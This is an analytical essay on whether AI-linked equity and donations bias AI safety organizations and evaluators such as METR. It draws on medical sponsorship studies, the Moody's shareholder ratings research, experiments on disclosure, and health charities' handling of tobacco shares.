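A study is sponsored when a company pays for it, often through the researchers' institution, whether or not anyone on the team gains personally. *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research* (Bekelman, Li and Gross, 2003) combined eight articles covering 1,140 studies and found that the odds of a pro-industry conclusion were 3.6 times as high with industry sponsorship. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence.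 It found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

Much of what safety organizations publish weighs evidence and recommends action, so it is more like a clinical guideline than a drug trial. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) reviewed such documents in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* and concluded that authors' financial conflicts are associated with favourable recommendations. A summary of the journal version, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reports that favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely with a conflict.

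| Study | Money measured | Sample | Favourable finding, with the money compared to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado | Authors' stock in the funder | 509 trials | Odds 3.53 times as high |
| Ahn and colleagues | Any payment to lead investigators | 195 trials | Odds 3.57 times as high |
| Bekelman and colleagues | Industry sponsorship | 1,140 studies | Odds 3.60 times as high |
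| Lundh and colleagues | Industry sponsorship | 75 papers | 1.27 times as likely (results), 1.34 (conclusions) |
| Nejstgaard and colleagues | Authors' financial conflicts | 21 studies | 1.26 times as likely |

Only the first row is about equity alone. A difference also looks larger in odds than in probabilities. In Ahn and colleagues' sample, a success rate of 78% is 1.5 times a success rate of 52%, but the odds of success are 3.2 times as high.

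Many universities own shares in the companies whose products they test. Bekelman and colleagues reported that roughly two thirds of academic institutions held equity in start-ups that sponsored research there. These holdings are probably the closest medical parallel to a safety organization's endowment, but nobody seems to have compared the results of that research with those from universities that owned no shares in the sponsor.

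### Bias, or better drugs?

None of these studies assigned shares or funding at random. A company usually pays for a large trial only after smaller ones have gone well, so its trials should succeed more often than average. Researchers may also buy or accept shares because they already have good reason to think a drug works. Lundh and Bero (2017) add in *The ties that bind* that authors with ties often work on company-funded trials, and suggest this is one reason studies of authors' ties have disagreed.

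Companies may also leave failed trials unpublished, which would make the published ones look too successful even if every investigator had been scrupulous. Ahn and colleagues say this may explain their own result, but nobody knows how common financial ties are among unpublished trials.

Thomas Stossel, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, called the pursuit of conflicts of interest a "waste of time". He thought the evidence of harm to patients was overblown, and that critics who dislike a study's design should criticize the design itself. But differences in design, as usually measured, do not explain the gap in results between sponsored studies and others. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to groups, keeping track of them or reporting all the outcomes, and were better at keeping participants from knowing who had received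 which treatment.

Any bias must therefore enter through choices that these checks miss. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado mention screening out unsuitable patients in a preliminary phase and converting a graded measure into a yes-or-no outcome. AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide which dangerous abilities to test, how hard to try to bring them out, and what score is high enough to worry about. Two honest teams could make these choices differently, and a reader checking their code would find nothing wrong with either team's work.

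In the six papers that checked, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results 83% as often as those of other studies. This is hard to explain by saying that companies back better drugs, which should produce better results but give authors no reason to write conclusions that don't match them. The evidence is thin, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 98%. Some of the gap in medicine between sponsored and other studies is probably bias, though the raw differences almost certainly overstate the bias.

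### Moody's and its largest shareholders

Moody's, a credit rating agency, grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. It became a separate listed company in October 2000. Over the following decade, two investment firms, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. Both had large investments in companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) compares Moody's ratings with those its main rival, S&P, gave the same bonds. This controls for most factors that would affect both agencies' opinion of a company, such as a recession or rising debts. The study covers 9,550 bonds issued between 2001 and 2010, and counts a company as connected if it had made up at least 0.25% of either shareholder's portfolio in each of the past four quarters.

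Moody's rated the connected companies' bonds 0.467 notches higher than S&P did, after adjustment for company and bond features. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A2 to A1. An extra notch from Moody's saves the issuer of an average bond about $400,000 a year in interest, so the difference would save nearly $190,000 a year. When both agencies made the same downgrade to a connected company's bond, Moody's made it 71 days later, but there was no such delay for upgrades.

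Moody's does not seem to have favoured Berkshire's companies simply because they were sound. Before Moody's listed its shares, it had not rated the same companies more favourably than S&P did. It also favoured companies more when the shareholder's investment was larger or older. Kedia and colleagues found no sign that Moody's knew something S&P had missed. The favoured companies had no lower risk of default under a standard model, and the price of insurance against default did not react more strongly when Moody's changed their ratings.

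*Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017), the published version of the research, found the same pattern when comparing Moody's with a third agency, Fitch. It also found weak evidence that S&P favoured companies connected to a large shareholder of S&P's parent company. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* estimates how Berkshire's companies would have been rated if Moody's had not gone public, and also concludes that their actual ratings were inflated.

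Moody's told the Financial Times that overlapping ownership had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions" and that it kept its analysts separate from the commercial side of the business.

Jiang (2019) makes the strongest criticism of the method in *Semiparametric Estimation of a Credit Rating Model*, which points out that Moody's has many other shareholders. About 90% of the bonds Moody's rated came from companies in which at least one of those shareholders had invested. In Jiang's example, Moody's raises the ratings of Goldman Sachs's companies by one notch and does nothing for Berkshire's, but the method still finds half a notch of favouritism towards Berkshire. An error of that size could account for the entire 0.467. Even then, Moody's would be favouring the companies of an owner other than the one the study named.

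Jiang measured companies' connections to more than 1,500 Moody's shareholders and still found higher ratings for well-connected companies. Low-quality bonds got little favourable treatment, perhaps because overrating them would put Moody's reputation at greater risk. The effect also dipped among the most closely connected tenth of companies, where Berkshire's investments are concentrated, possibly because of public concern about Buffett's stake, Jiang suggests. But Jiang modelled Moody's ratings without subtracting S&P's, so well-connected companies may have been rated higher partly because they were better companies.

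Nobody has shown that a shareholder asked Moody's for anything, and Kedia and colleagues think none needed to. Berkshire's main investments are public knowledge, and a company about to issue bonds has every reason to mention that Berkshire owns part of it. The listing also seems to have made Moody's more generous to issuers in general. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014), by the same researchers, found that its ratings became more favourable to bond issuers, compared with S&P's. Former employees told the US commission on the 2008 financial crisis that Moody's had changed after the listing, and one testified that it rewarded compliant analysts with promotions, bonuses and stock options. Moody's therefore came under pressure to please both paying customers and shareholders at the same time.

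### Bias without intent, and the limits of disclosure

People can favour their own side while trying to be accurate. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of volunteers the same file on a lawsuit, assigned each person a side, and paid them for accurately predicting what a judge would award. Those on the plaintiff's side predicted higher awards than those on the defendant's. The gap was smaller among people who learned their side only after reading the file. This suggests that much of the bias comes from how people take in evidence, before they decide what to say about it.

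Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, but it can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more if the volunteers' estimates were high suggested higher values than advisers who were paid for accuracy, and they went higher still when they had to disclose how they were paid. The volunteers allowed for the bias, but not enough. Ahn and colleagues suggest moral licensing as an explanation, in which advisers feel entitled to exaggerate once they have warned their audience.

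Expert readers may not adjust much for disclosures either. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes an experiment in which general practitioners read summaries of company-funded drug trials. One version did not mention funding, another named the funder, and a third also listed the authors' conflicts of interest. The experiment found no evidence that this information had a large effect on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions.

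Disclosure also depends on people's honesty and memory. Ahn and colleagues searched online and found ties for 34 investigators who had declared none in the journal, about 15% of all those with ties. A safety organization should still publish what it owns, because researchers can't study the effect of holdings they don't know about, but publishing them doesn't mean readers will correct for the bias.

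### What AI company staff say about their own equity

Some employees of frontier developers have publicly discussed their shares. In late 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Someone asked why he was comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to train further or release.

Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, because decisions in favour of safety, especially dropping out of the AI race, could cost employees a lot of money. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job. He gave weight to what he could donate, but also to his own security, freedom and family. He added that refusing equity would not remove every such pressure, since people may also avoid making trouble to protect a cash salary.

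Another Anthropic employee was less worried, writing that equity "doesn't affect my decisionmaking that much". This employee could not remember thinking about the shares while arguing inside the company for something commercially costly, and thought friends, colleagues and even whether one lives in Berkeley or San Francisco had far more influence. A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that sways them, so not noticing an influence is poor evidence that it is absent. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt the claim, but still thought the shares were a tiny part of the problem.

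The lawsuit experiment supports the reader's point about self-knowledge, because its volunteers were biased even though they were paid to be accurate. The employee may still be right that social pressure matters more. Medical research can't settle that, because Nejstgaard and colleagues were uncertain whether nonfinancial conflicts affect recommendations.

Owning shares might make a warning more persuasive, because the person giving it stands to lose money. One participant thought this could persuade colleagues who own the same shares. It would probably not persuade the public, since many people assume that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

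The employee argued that personal shares add little bias. Colleagues who wanted to donate shares to similar causes owned far more equity, so the employee would have had 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed without owning any. This is the employee's most important point for charities, because it also means that people can want the share price to rise even if they will never receive any of the money.

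No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI researchers or organizations that own equity reach softer conclusions than those that don't. To test this with the method used for Moody's, a researcher could take models that several organizations had evaluated and check whether one became more lenient than the others after it acquired a stake. The main obstacles are the small number of such organizations and the lack of public information about what they own.

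### What carries over to an endowment

A researcher usually has less personal money at stake in an employer's endowment than in shares of their own. In the earlier example, an organization held $80 million in one developer, and a damaging report lowered the value of those shares by 5%. That cost the organization $200,000 a year, or $4,000 per person if 50 staff shared the loss equally. A researcher who personally owned $1 million of the shares would lose $50,000 at once from the same fall. The medical results on authors who owned stock therefore probably overstate the bias to expect from an endowment.

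But some people would feel the loss more than others. A director who decides whether to publish the report may also have to decide whose job to cut. Moody's analysts had no obvious personal gain when one of Berkshire's companies borrowed more cheaply, but their pay and promotion depended on an employer that had reason to keep Berkshire happy.

Paying an institution instead of an individual does not necessarily prevent bias. When Ahn and colleagues published their results, a representative of the British drug industry told The Pharmaceutical Journal that trial funding in the UK goes to organizations such as universities and hospital trusts, not to individuals. But most sponsorship money goes to institutions, and sponsored studies still tend to favour the sponsor. A sponsor, however, can help design the study and can refuse to fund the next one. An AI developer has no such power over a charity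 that owns its shares, because a critic's shares are worth as much as anyone else's.

The Moody's study is an even closer match for a safety organization whose funder owns AI shares. Berkshire owned shares in Moody's and in companies that Moody's rated. A foundation may likewise fund an evaluator and own shares in the developer that the evaluator assesses. If the evaluator knew what the foundation owned and hoped to have its grant renewed, it could favor the developer without being told to. An organization that gets 70% of its income from one foundation also depends on that foundation more than Moody's depended on any shareholder. However, a foundation that cares about AI safety may want its grantees to criticize the developer, whereas Berkshire had little reason to want lower ratings for companies it had invested in.

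If safety organizations behaved like Moody's, their bias would be easy to miss, because it would mostly affect borderline judgements and the timing of bad news. Moody's was more likely to favour connected companies when their bonds were near the boundary between investment grade and speculative grade, where a better rating is worth the most. An AI evaluator makes a similar judgement when a model's score is close to the level at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. Timing may matter even more, because testers sometimes get only days with an unreleased model. A warning that came 71 days late would probably arrive after the public had started using the model.

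A good cause can also make bias harder to recognize. People who soften a report to protect their own shares may realize they are being selfish, but a director who does so to protect the endowment can think of the safety research the money will pay for. The lawsuit experiment suggests that researchers would be partly protected from bias if they didn't learn what the endowment owns until they had written their conclusions. Keeping the holdings from them would be easier with a diversified fund run by outside managers than with a famous gift of Anthropic shares, and it would not help if the director who approves the report already knows what they are.

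## Are AI safety organizations captured by AI-linked money?

A watchdog is captured when it comes to serve the industry it watches. The research on Moody's suggests that this can happen without bribes or orders, and critics believe that money from AI shares is capturing AI safety organizations in the same way. Some critics think the money makes these organizations too gentle with Anthropic, while others think the organizations are being paid to frighten the public.

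A financial tie doesn't prove capture. Critics would also need to show that organizations with the tie act differently from similar ones without it, or that an organization changed its behaviour when the money arrived. Such comparisons are lacking for AI, so most of the argument is about the financial ties themselves.

### Can METR afford for Anthropic to fail?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of Anthropic's employees, and named METR as an example. Kevin Bass responded on X with what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He argued that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, that Good Ventures supports most of the organizations around METR, and that people who want careers in those organizations can't risk disrupting the growth of the shares.

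This argument applies even if no one at METR is greedy. Suppose METR's staff want stricter oversight of AI companies and expect their funders to pay for more of it if Anthropic does well. A report that badly damaged Anthropic would then also set back the staff's own cause.

Bass's conclusion depends on a chain of links between the shares and METR. Gyges (2026) traced part of the money more carefully in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and METR publishes a list of its main supporters.

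| Bass's claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures owns Moskovitz's Anthropic shares | Unconfirmed. His spokesman said a nonprofit has them but would not name it. |
| The shares were worth more than $7.7 billion | Plausible, but the latest available tax return ends before the transfer. |
| Good Ventures is the main funder of the groups around METR | Moskovitz and Tuna's money pays for most of Coefficient's grants, but METR's list names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient. |
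| That money reaches METR | Gyges found $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. |
| Many of METR's funders would go under if Anthropic did | Very unlikely for Good Ventures, which had $7.94 billion before the transfer. |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | Wrong. METR refuses money from frontier developers and their employees, though it uses their free tokens. |

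Even if Anthropic's shares became worthless, Good Ventures could fund grants of $1 billion a year for almost eight years with $7.94 billion. It might well cut its grants after such a loss, but it would not have to close.

Bass may also have focused on the wrong funder. METR lists donations recommended by Tallinn's adviser, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and funding from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, another early Anthropic investor. But it also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, whose money did not come from AI companies.

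Suppose a fifth of METR's income came from Good Ventures, Anthropic shares made up 59% of the foundation's portfolio, and the foundation cut every grant in proportion to its losses. If Anthropic became worthless, METR would lose about 12% of its income. If a damaging report took 5% off Anthropic's share price, METR would lose about 0.6%. The first loss would be serious but survivable, and the second is too small to give METR much reason to soften such a report.

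Gyges, who traced the RAND grant, suspects that Coefficient and RAND both expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes that this can't be proved. Most of the essay's case rests on personal ties. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Holden Karnofsky, who left Coefficient and joined Anthropic, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges argues that METR's staff would have to recuse themselves under the independence rules for accountants.

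Curi (2026) found similar doubts among White House officials and AI executives in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also point out that the research community has always been small and people who have worked at frontier developers are well qualified to test their models.

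These ties would remain even if every funder sold its Anthropic shares. Anthropic could also still end METR's access, which seems a stronger reason for caution than a 0.6% loss of income.

Critics also have to compare METR with the available alternatives. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate. METR appears to meet it, since Bass's complaint is about shares someone else owns. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly, although Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A firm that depends on Anthropic's fees has a much more direct reason to please it than METR does.

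The method used for Moody's could test this if METR, Accenture and Anthropic's third evaluator, SecureBio, all assessed the same models. Accenture's fees would make it a poor benchmark, so the comparison would also need an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic. Investigations of other companies can't settle the question. If Coefficient's money comes partly from Anthropic shares, Redwood, which Coefficient funds, was investigating a competitor of Anthropic when it worked on the OpenAI incident.

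### Donors who never give an order

A subtler charge is that AI money will shape the field without anyone applying pressure. Anthropic's employees have pledged billions to charity, and they will mostly support work they believe in. They tend to think that a careful company should build advanced AI, so research that makes models more reliable, or tests that fit into a developer's own safety policy, will probably appeal to them more than a campaign to shut down training. The groups they favor will be able to hire more people and run more projects, and those groups' view of the problem will start to look like the mainstream one.

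This could happen without any campaigner losing money. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI safety organizations receive $500 million a year, of which $100 million goes to groups that want binding limits on AI. New donors then add $1 billion a year and give 5% of it to those groups. The groups' income rises by half, to $150 million, but their share of the field's money falls from 20% to 10%.

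Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the nonprofit, which evaluates AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted, and Transluce accepts no funding that gives a donor editorial control. But if Anthropic's employees stopped giving, Transluce would have to replace almost a third of its income, and a director would find that hard to ignore when deciding which projects to start.

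A field can become lopsided without anyone doing anything wrong, because people are entitled to fund what they believe in. This could happen in AI safety even though Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree with one another and some may well give to groups that want to stop their employer. Government bodies and older foundations also fund AI safety, and could dilute Anthropic's influence if their funding grew fast enough.

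The charge of capture has more to do with donors' beliefs than with their shares. An engineer who sold all their Anthropic shares on the first possible day would probably still rather fund evaluations than a campaign to halt training. More donors from outside the industry would solve that problem, but divestment would not.

People who make this argument predict that within five years, money from Anthropic shares will provide more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding, and that groups recommending binding limits will grow more slowly than the rest. They say they would accept that they were wrong if most of the funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

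Slow growth among campaigning groups would still be ambiguous, because donors might think the campaigns don't work. Following research groups that change their position would be more informative. If a group began calling for a halt to training and its AI-linked donors left at a much higher rate than its other donors, that would be good evidence for the charge.

### Waiting for a better time to sell

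Some effective altruists accuse AI investors in their own movement of finding reasons not to sell. A donor plans to sell AI shares and give the money to AI safety, but the price keeps rising, so it seems better to wait. Waiting makes sense only if there will be time to spend the money before AI becomes dangerous, so the donor has a motive to believe there will be. The donor also has a motive to dismiss a pause as impractical, since a pause could end the gains. Moving the shares into a donor-advised fund does not remove these motives, because the donor still wants more to give away.

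Donors who expect their shares to rise sharply have more to lose from a pause than they would if they expected the price to stay the same. Someone who has $10 million of shares and expects them to grow tenfold is counting on $100 million for charity. If a pause cut the price by 40% and ended the growth, $6 million would remain. The donor would experience that as a loss of $94 million, although the shares had fallen by $4 million.

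Defenders of waiting reply that selling too early could cost the cause a fortune, but this general argument is much weaker than it was in 2024. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to 50%, their shares would do ten times as well as an index fund. They already make up about half of the S&P 500, so even if they became the entire index, their shares could do only about twice as well as the index from here. A single developer's shares could still do much better or much worse than that.

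Many Anthropic employees were reluctant to sell in February, which is consistent with the accusation but equally consistent with ordinary optimism. The end of the lockups in 2027 will be a better test. Holders could answer the accusation by publishing a schedule of sales and keeping to it. If they kept finding new reasons to wait as the price rose, that would support the critics.

Selling Anthropic shares would not always answer the charge of capture. One writer who urges AI safety donors to sell quickly also recommends investing the proceeds aggressively until superintelligence arrives, because by a very rough estimate they could grow 400-fold as a share of the world's wealth. A donor who followed this advice would no longer depend on Anthropic but would have as much reason as before to delay spending.

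Several people have risked or given up large sums to speak out. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives", and probably gave up millions. These cases show that equity doesn't always keep people quiet. But any employees who changed their views to fit their financial interests would have stayed in their jobs, and nobody outside would have heard about it.

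### Who signed the MisAnthropic Statement?

Another charge is that organizations agree with Anthropic's critics but keep quiet for fear of losing money. The best-known example concerns a protest on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees.

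According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organized the statement. It also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally. CAIS's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a "rare coalition", with some justification, since they include three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal and the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

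About 90 people signed the statement, including leaders of CAIS, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. CAIS's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, reportedly said that others supported it privately but were afraid to sign.

An organization could reasonably fear losing donations if it signed the statement, even if no donor had threatened anyone. Suppose it thinks it has a 20% chance of a $1 million gift from Anthropic's employees, and that signing would reduce the chance to 5%. Signing would then cost it $150,000 on average. One more name on a list of 90 would add little to the statement's influence, so a director who agreed with every word might still decide not to sign.

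The list of names can't show how often this happened. No signatory lists an affiliation with METR, Redwood Research, Epoch AI or Transluce, although Geoff Ralston, a METR donor, signed. But evaluators have other reasons not to sign. METR had begun working inside Anthropic a month earlier and could have lost its access. An auditor who publicly condemns a client before finishing the audit also looks biased. And some evaluators may have disagreed with the statement, because it goes well beyond safety research and accuses Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power".

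The signatures of Hendrycks and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are evidence against the charge of capture. In March, neither man's organization had a published policy on gifts from frontier developers' staff, so both organizations may have risked losing such gifts when their leaders signed. An anonymous survey of safety organizations could show how many others wanted to sign. It should have separate questions about fear of losing grants, fear of losing access, and disagreement with the text, because only the first would be evidence that money had kept people quiet.

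### Does AI money pay for alarm instead?

The opposite accusation is that AI money pays for warnings, which make the products sound powerful and lead to rules that only the biggest companies can follow. Bass makes this accusation too, claiming that METR's funders also support the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism about AI, and are therefore "selling the problem, and then selling the solution".

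If the money buys leniency, evaluators should play down dangers, whereas they should exaggerate them if it buys alarm. Bass combines these two accusations, which makes his theory almost impossible to disprove, because he could treat a reassuring report from METR as leniency and an alarming one as hype. For example, METR recently found that the speed of Anthropic's AI development had nearly doubled. Critics of Anthropic cite this as a reason to stop the company, but an investor could take it as a reason to buy the shares.

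Alexander gives three replies to the accusation that AI companies spread alarm for profit. First, he says people with nothing to gain are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher. Second, company leaders were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. Third, Alexander says spreading alarm would be an incredibly stupid way to make money.

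These are good answers to the claim that companies invented the fear, but weaker answers to the claim that AI money amplifies it. Someone who has sincerely held a belief for a decade can reach a far larger audience once rich people pay for articles, fellowships and campaigns. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to compare how much coverage the risk received before and after the money arrived, and account for AI itself having become more dangerous.

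The safety movement's positions on legislation are better evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for withholding support for California's AI safety bill until legislators removed key provisions, and for drafting a bill, since leaked, that would weaken state efforts. If AI money had bought the movement's support for rules that suit Anthropic, its campaigners would be unlikely to attack the rules Anthropic prefers.

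Strict rules could still help established companies by accident. A halt to training new models, with existing ones still in use, would protect today's leading developers from new competitors. But AI shares fell after the November elections, which suggests that investors don't expect restrictions to be profitable.

Some of the people who spread the accusation also have an interest in the outcome. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorted more than 10,000 tweets into nine lines of attack, including attacks on METR. All nine became more common immediately after Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Many of the loudest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the AI industry supports.

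Johnston found the tweets by searching for these attacks, so the results can't show what fraction of all criticism comes from insiders. Some of the accounts had no known ties to the industry. Johnston also has a side in the dispute, having founded a group called The Midas Project and later signed the MisAnthropic Statement. A critic's motives don't affect whether METR's funders own Anthropic shares.

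### When people with AI-linked money attack AI companies

The organizations accused of capture can point to their own behaviour. In a Semafor interview reported by The Next Web, Coefficient's Alexander Berger said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He defended paying for outside scrutiny of AI companies, saying that governments move too slowly and "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He acknowledged much more contact with the OpenAI Foundation, which hired one of his colleagues and compares notes with Coefficient.

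Berger is right about Coefficient's past grants, but Anthropic shares could pay for many of the next ones. Outsiders could check his claim against Coefficient's grant renewals. If it renewed grants to organizations that had criticized Anthropic as readily as to others, its independence would be hard to dispute.

The Future of Life Institute is a more striking case because Tallinn is one of its five directors. Its chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" the day before the company's shares began trading, and urged investors to think about the lives of their loved ones. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, told Anthropic to immediately stop working on self-improving AI. Their statements show that having a major investor on the board is not enough to silence an organization.

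But the institute is funded by its own endowment and doesn't need money from Anthropic or Tallinn. The case therefore shows that an organization with its own money can attack a director's investment, not that a group that needed Tallinn's next grant would do the same.

Tallinn has also gone further than most of the groups he funds. Dina reported that when he called for a halt to training, he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if humans lose control of AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that owners of AI shares come to believe whatever protects the share price.

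But his interview probably cost him very little. Suppose he owned $1 billion of AI shares (he has not disclosed the real figure) and a halt would cut their value by 40%, or $400 million. If the interview made a halt 0.01 percentage points more likely, its expected cost to him was $40,000. A safety organization that lost a $1 million grant for saying the same thing might have to lay off five researchers.

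## What did health charities do with tobacco shares?

Doctors and health charities had a similar argument over tobacco shares, starting in the late 1970s. Most institutions that owned the shares kept them. Those that sold usually did so because the press had embarrassed them or because their leaders thought it wrong to profit from cigarettes. Hardly anyone seems to have asked whether the profits could help pay for the fight against smoking.

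### The American Medical Association

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of US doctors, opposed smoking long before it gave up tobacco shares. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Doctor's Dilemma* (1981), the AMA banned cigarette advertisements from its journal in 1953 and resolved in 1968 to oppose smoking "with every means at its command". Yet the retirement plan it ran for its members owned shares in the makers of Marlboro, Camel and Chesterfield cigarettes.

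In 1978 some of the AMA's younger doctors complained of hypocrisy in a confidential memo to its executive director. Blum and Daynard (1994), in *A Review of Divestment by Medical Organizations and Academic Institutions*, report that the AMA dismissed the memo, arguing that the tobacco companies were diversifying into other products and that its investment managers had a duty to seek the highest return. Blum was not a neutral historian, since he had introduced the resolution to sell the shares, but newspapers of the time support the outline of his account.

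In June 1981 the American Medical Association (AMA)'s House of Delegates voted to keep its tobacco shares, then worth $1.4 million. The voice vote was close, according to The Michigan Daily's *AMA refuses to sell tobacco stock* (1981). By the end of September the AMA had sold the shares, as The Christian Science Monitor's *AMA divests itself of tobacco stock* (1981) reported. There is no sign that they had become a worse investment in those three months, but the AMA's public standing had changed. The vote had led to "public condemnation and ridicule", according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Embarrassing Matter of the AMA’s Investment in Tobacco Stocks*.

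The tobacco shares the AMA sold made up only about 1.2% of its pension fund, which Stars and Stripes (1986) valued at $113 million. The association then wrote to every US medical school in 1986 urging them to do the same, and a decade later called on all physicians and hospitals to get out of tobacco investments, as the Los Angeles Times' *A Call to Consider* describes. In 1997, however, Physician's Weekly pointed out that the retirement plan for the AMA's own employees still invested in tobacco companies.

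### Universities and medical schools

Doctors Ought to Care, a campaign group that Blum led, persuaded several medical schools to sell tobacco shares in the 1980s and then tried to get whole universities to do the same. The table combines Blum and Daynard's account with the later history in Schanzenbach and Sitkoff.

| University | Decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Sold $40 million of shares around 1990 | Has owned tobacco shares through index funds |
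| Johns Hopkins | Sold in 1991 | Appears to use funds that include tobacco |
| Michigan | Sold in 2000 | Appears to use funds that include tobacco |
| California | Rejected a $55 million purchase in 2001 | Still excludes tobacco |
| Dartmouth | Sold in 2012 | Owns an S&P 500 fund that includes tobacco |
| Texas | Kept the shares after its chairman broke a tied vote | Banned smoking on campus |
| Yale | Refused to sell in 1991 | Rejected divestment again by 2004 |
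| Pennsylvania | Refused to sell in 2014 | |

Most universities never sold their tobacco shares, and the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Ongoing Relationships Between the Tobacco Industry and Universities* (2025) gives the profits as the reason. *It Might Surprise You Who Else Holds Tobacco Stock* (2018) reports that TIAA, the main pension provider for American academics, also refused to sell, though in 1996 it began offering a separate fund without tobacco shares. In 2020 the campaign group As You Sow found tobacco companies in the retirement plans of nine health companies, including Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson, according to Smokefree Movies' *Stock market played like a chess game* (2020).

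Most of the universities that sold their tobacco shares came to own some again without deciding to, as they moved their endowments into index funds and outside managers' funds. At the end of 2025 Dartmouth had more than $225 million in an S&P 500 fund. The University of California avoided this by creating its own index fund without tobacco. In 2009 it estimated that its policy had lost it $377.8 million. California's public pension system estimated that a similar policy cost it $3.7 billion between 2001 and 2021.

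Tobacco companies tried to stop universities from selling their tobacco shares. In 1991 Philip Morris executives visited Johns Hopkins but failed to change the trustees' minds. UCSF's *Secret tobacco industry documents show Philip Morris worked to preserve financial ties* (2004) describes how the company exploited medical schools' fear of losing research money. In a 1992 AMA survey, 52 of the 95 medical schools that replied said they accepted tobacco industry funding. Harvard's school of public health kept accepting it until 2002 and its medical school until 2004, more than a decade after the university had sold its shares.

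### The Gates Foundation and Comic Relief

In January 2007 the Los Angeles Times began a series on the investments of the Gates Foundation, the world's largest philanthropy. *Dark cloud over good works of Gates Foundation* (Piller, Sanders and Dixon, 2007) opened with a 14-month-old boy in Nigeria. A vaccination drive supported by the foundation had protected him from polio and measles, but he had trouble breathing, which people blamed on flares at a nearby oil plant. The foundation owned shares in several of the oil companies responsible for such flares.

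A newspaper found that the Gates Foundation had at least $8.7 billion invested in companies that undercut its charitable work or behaved irresponsibly in other ways, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Investments Often Don’t Jibe With Philanthropic Priorities* (2007). That was about a quarter of the foundation's $35 billion endowment.

The Gates Foundation at first promised to review its investments, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Reviews Investments* (2007) reported. But in *Our Investments* (2007), dated 11 January, it said it did not expect to change its approach. It argued that scoring companies would take expertise it lacked and time it preferred to spend on grants. It asked, for example, whether a company should fail if 1% of its output went into cigarette packaging. It also thought that companies would often not notice if it sold its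 shares. Its chief executive, Patty Stonesifer, called it "naive" to think that stockholders could change corporate practices, according to *Questions for Gates Foundation, Nigeria Funds* (2007).

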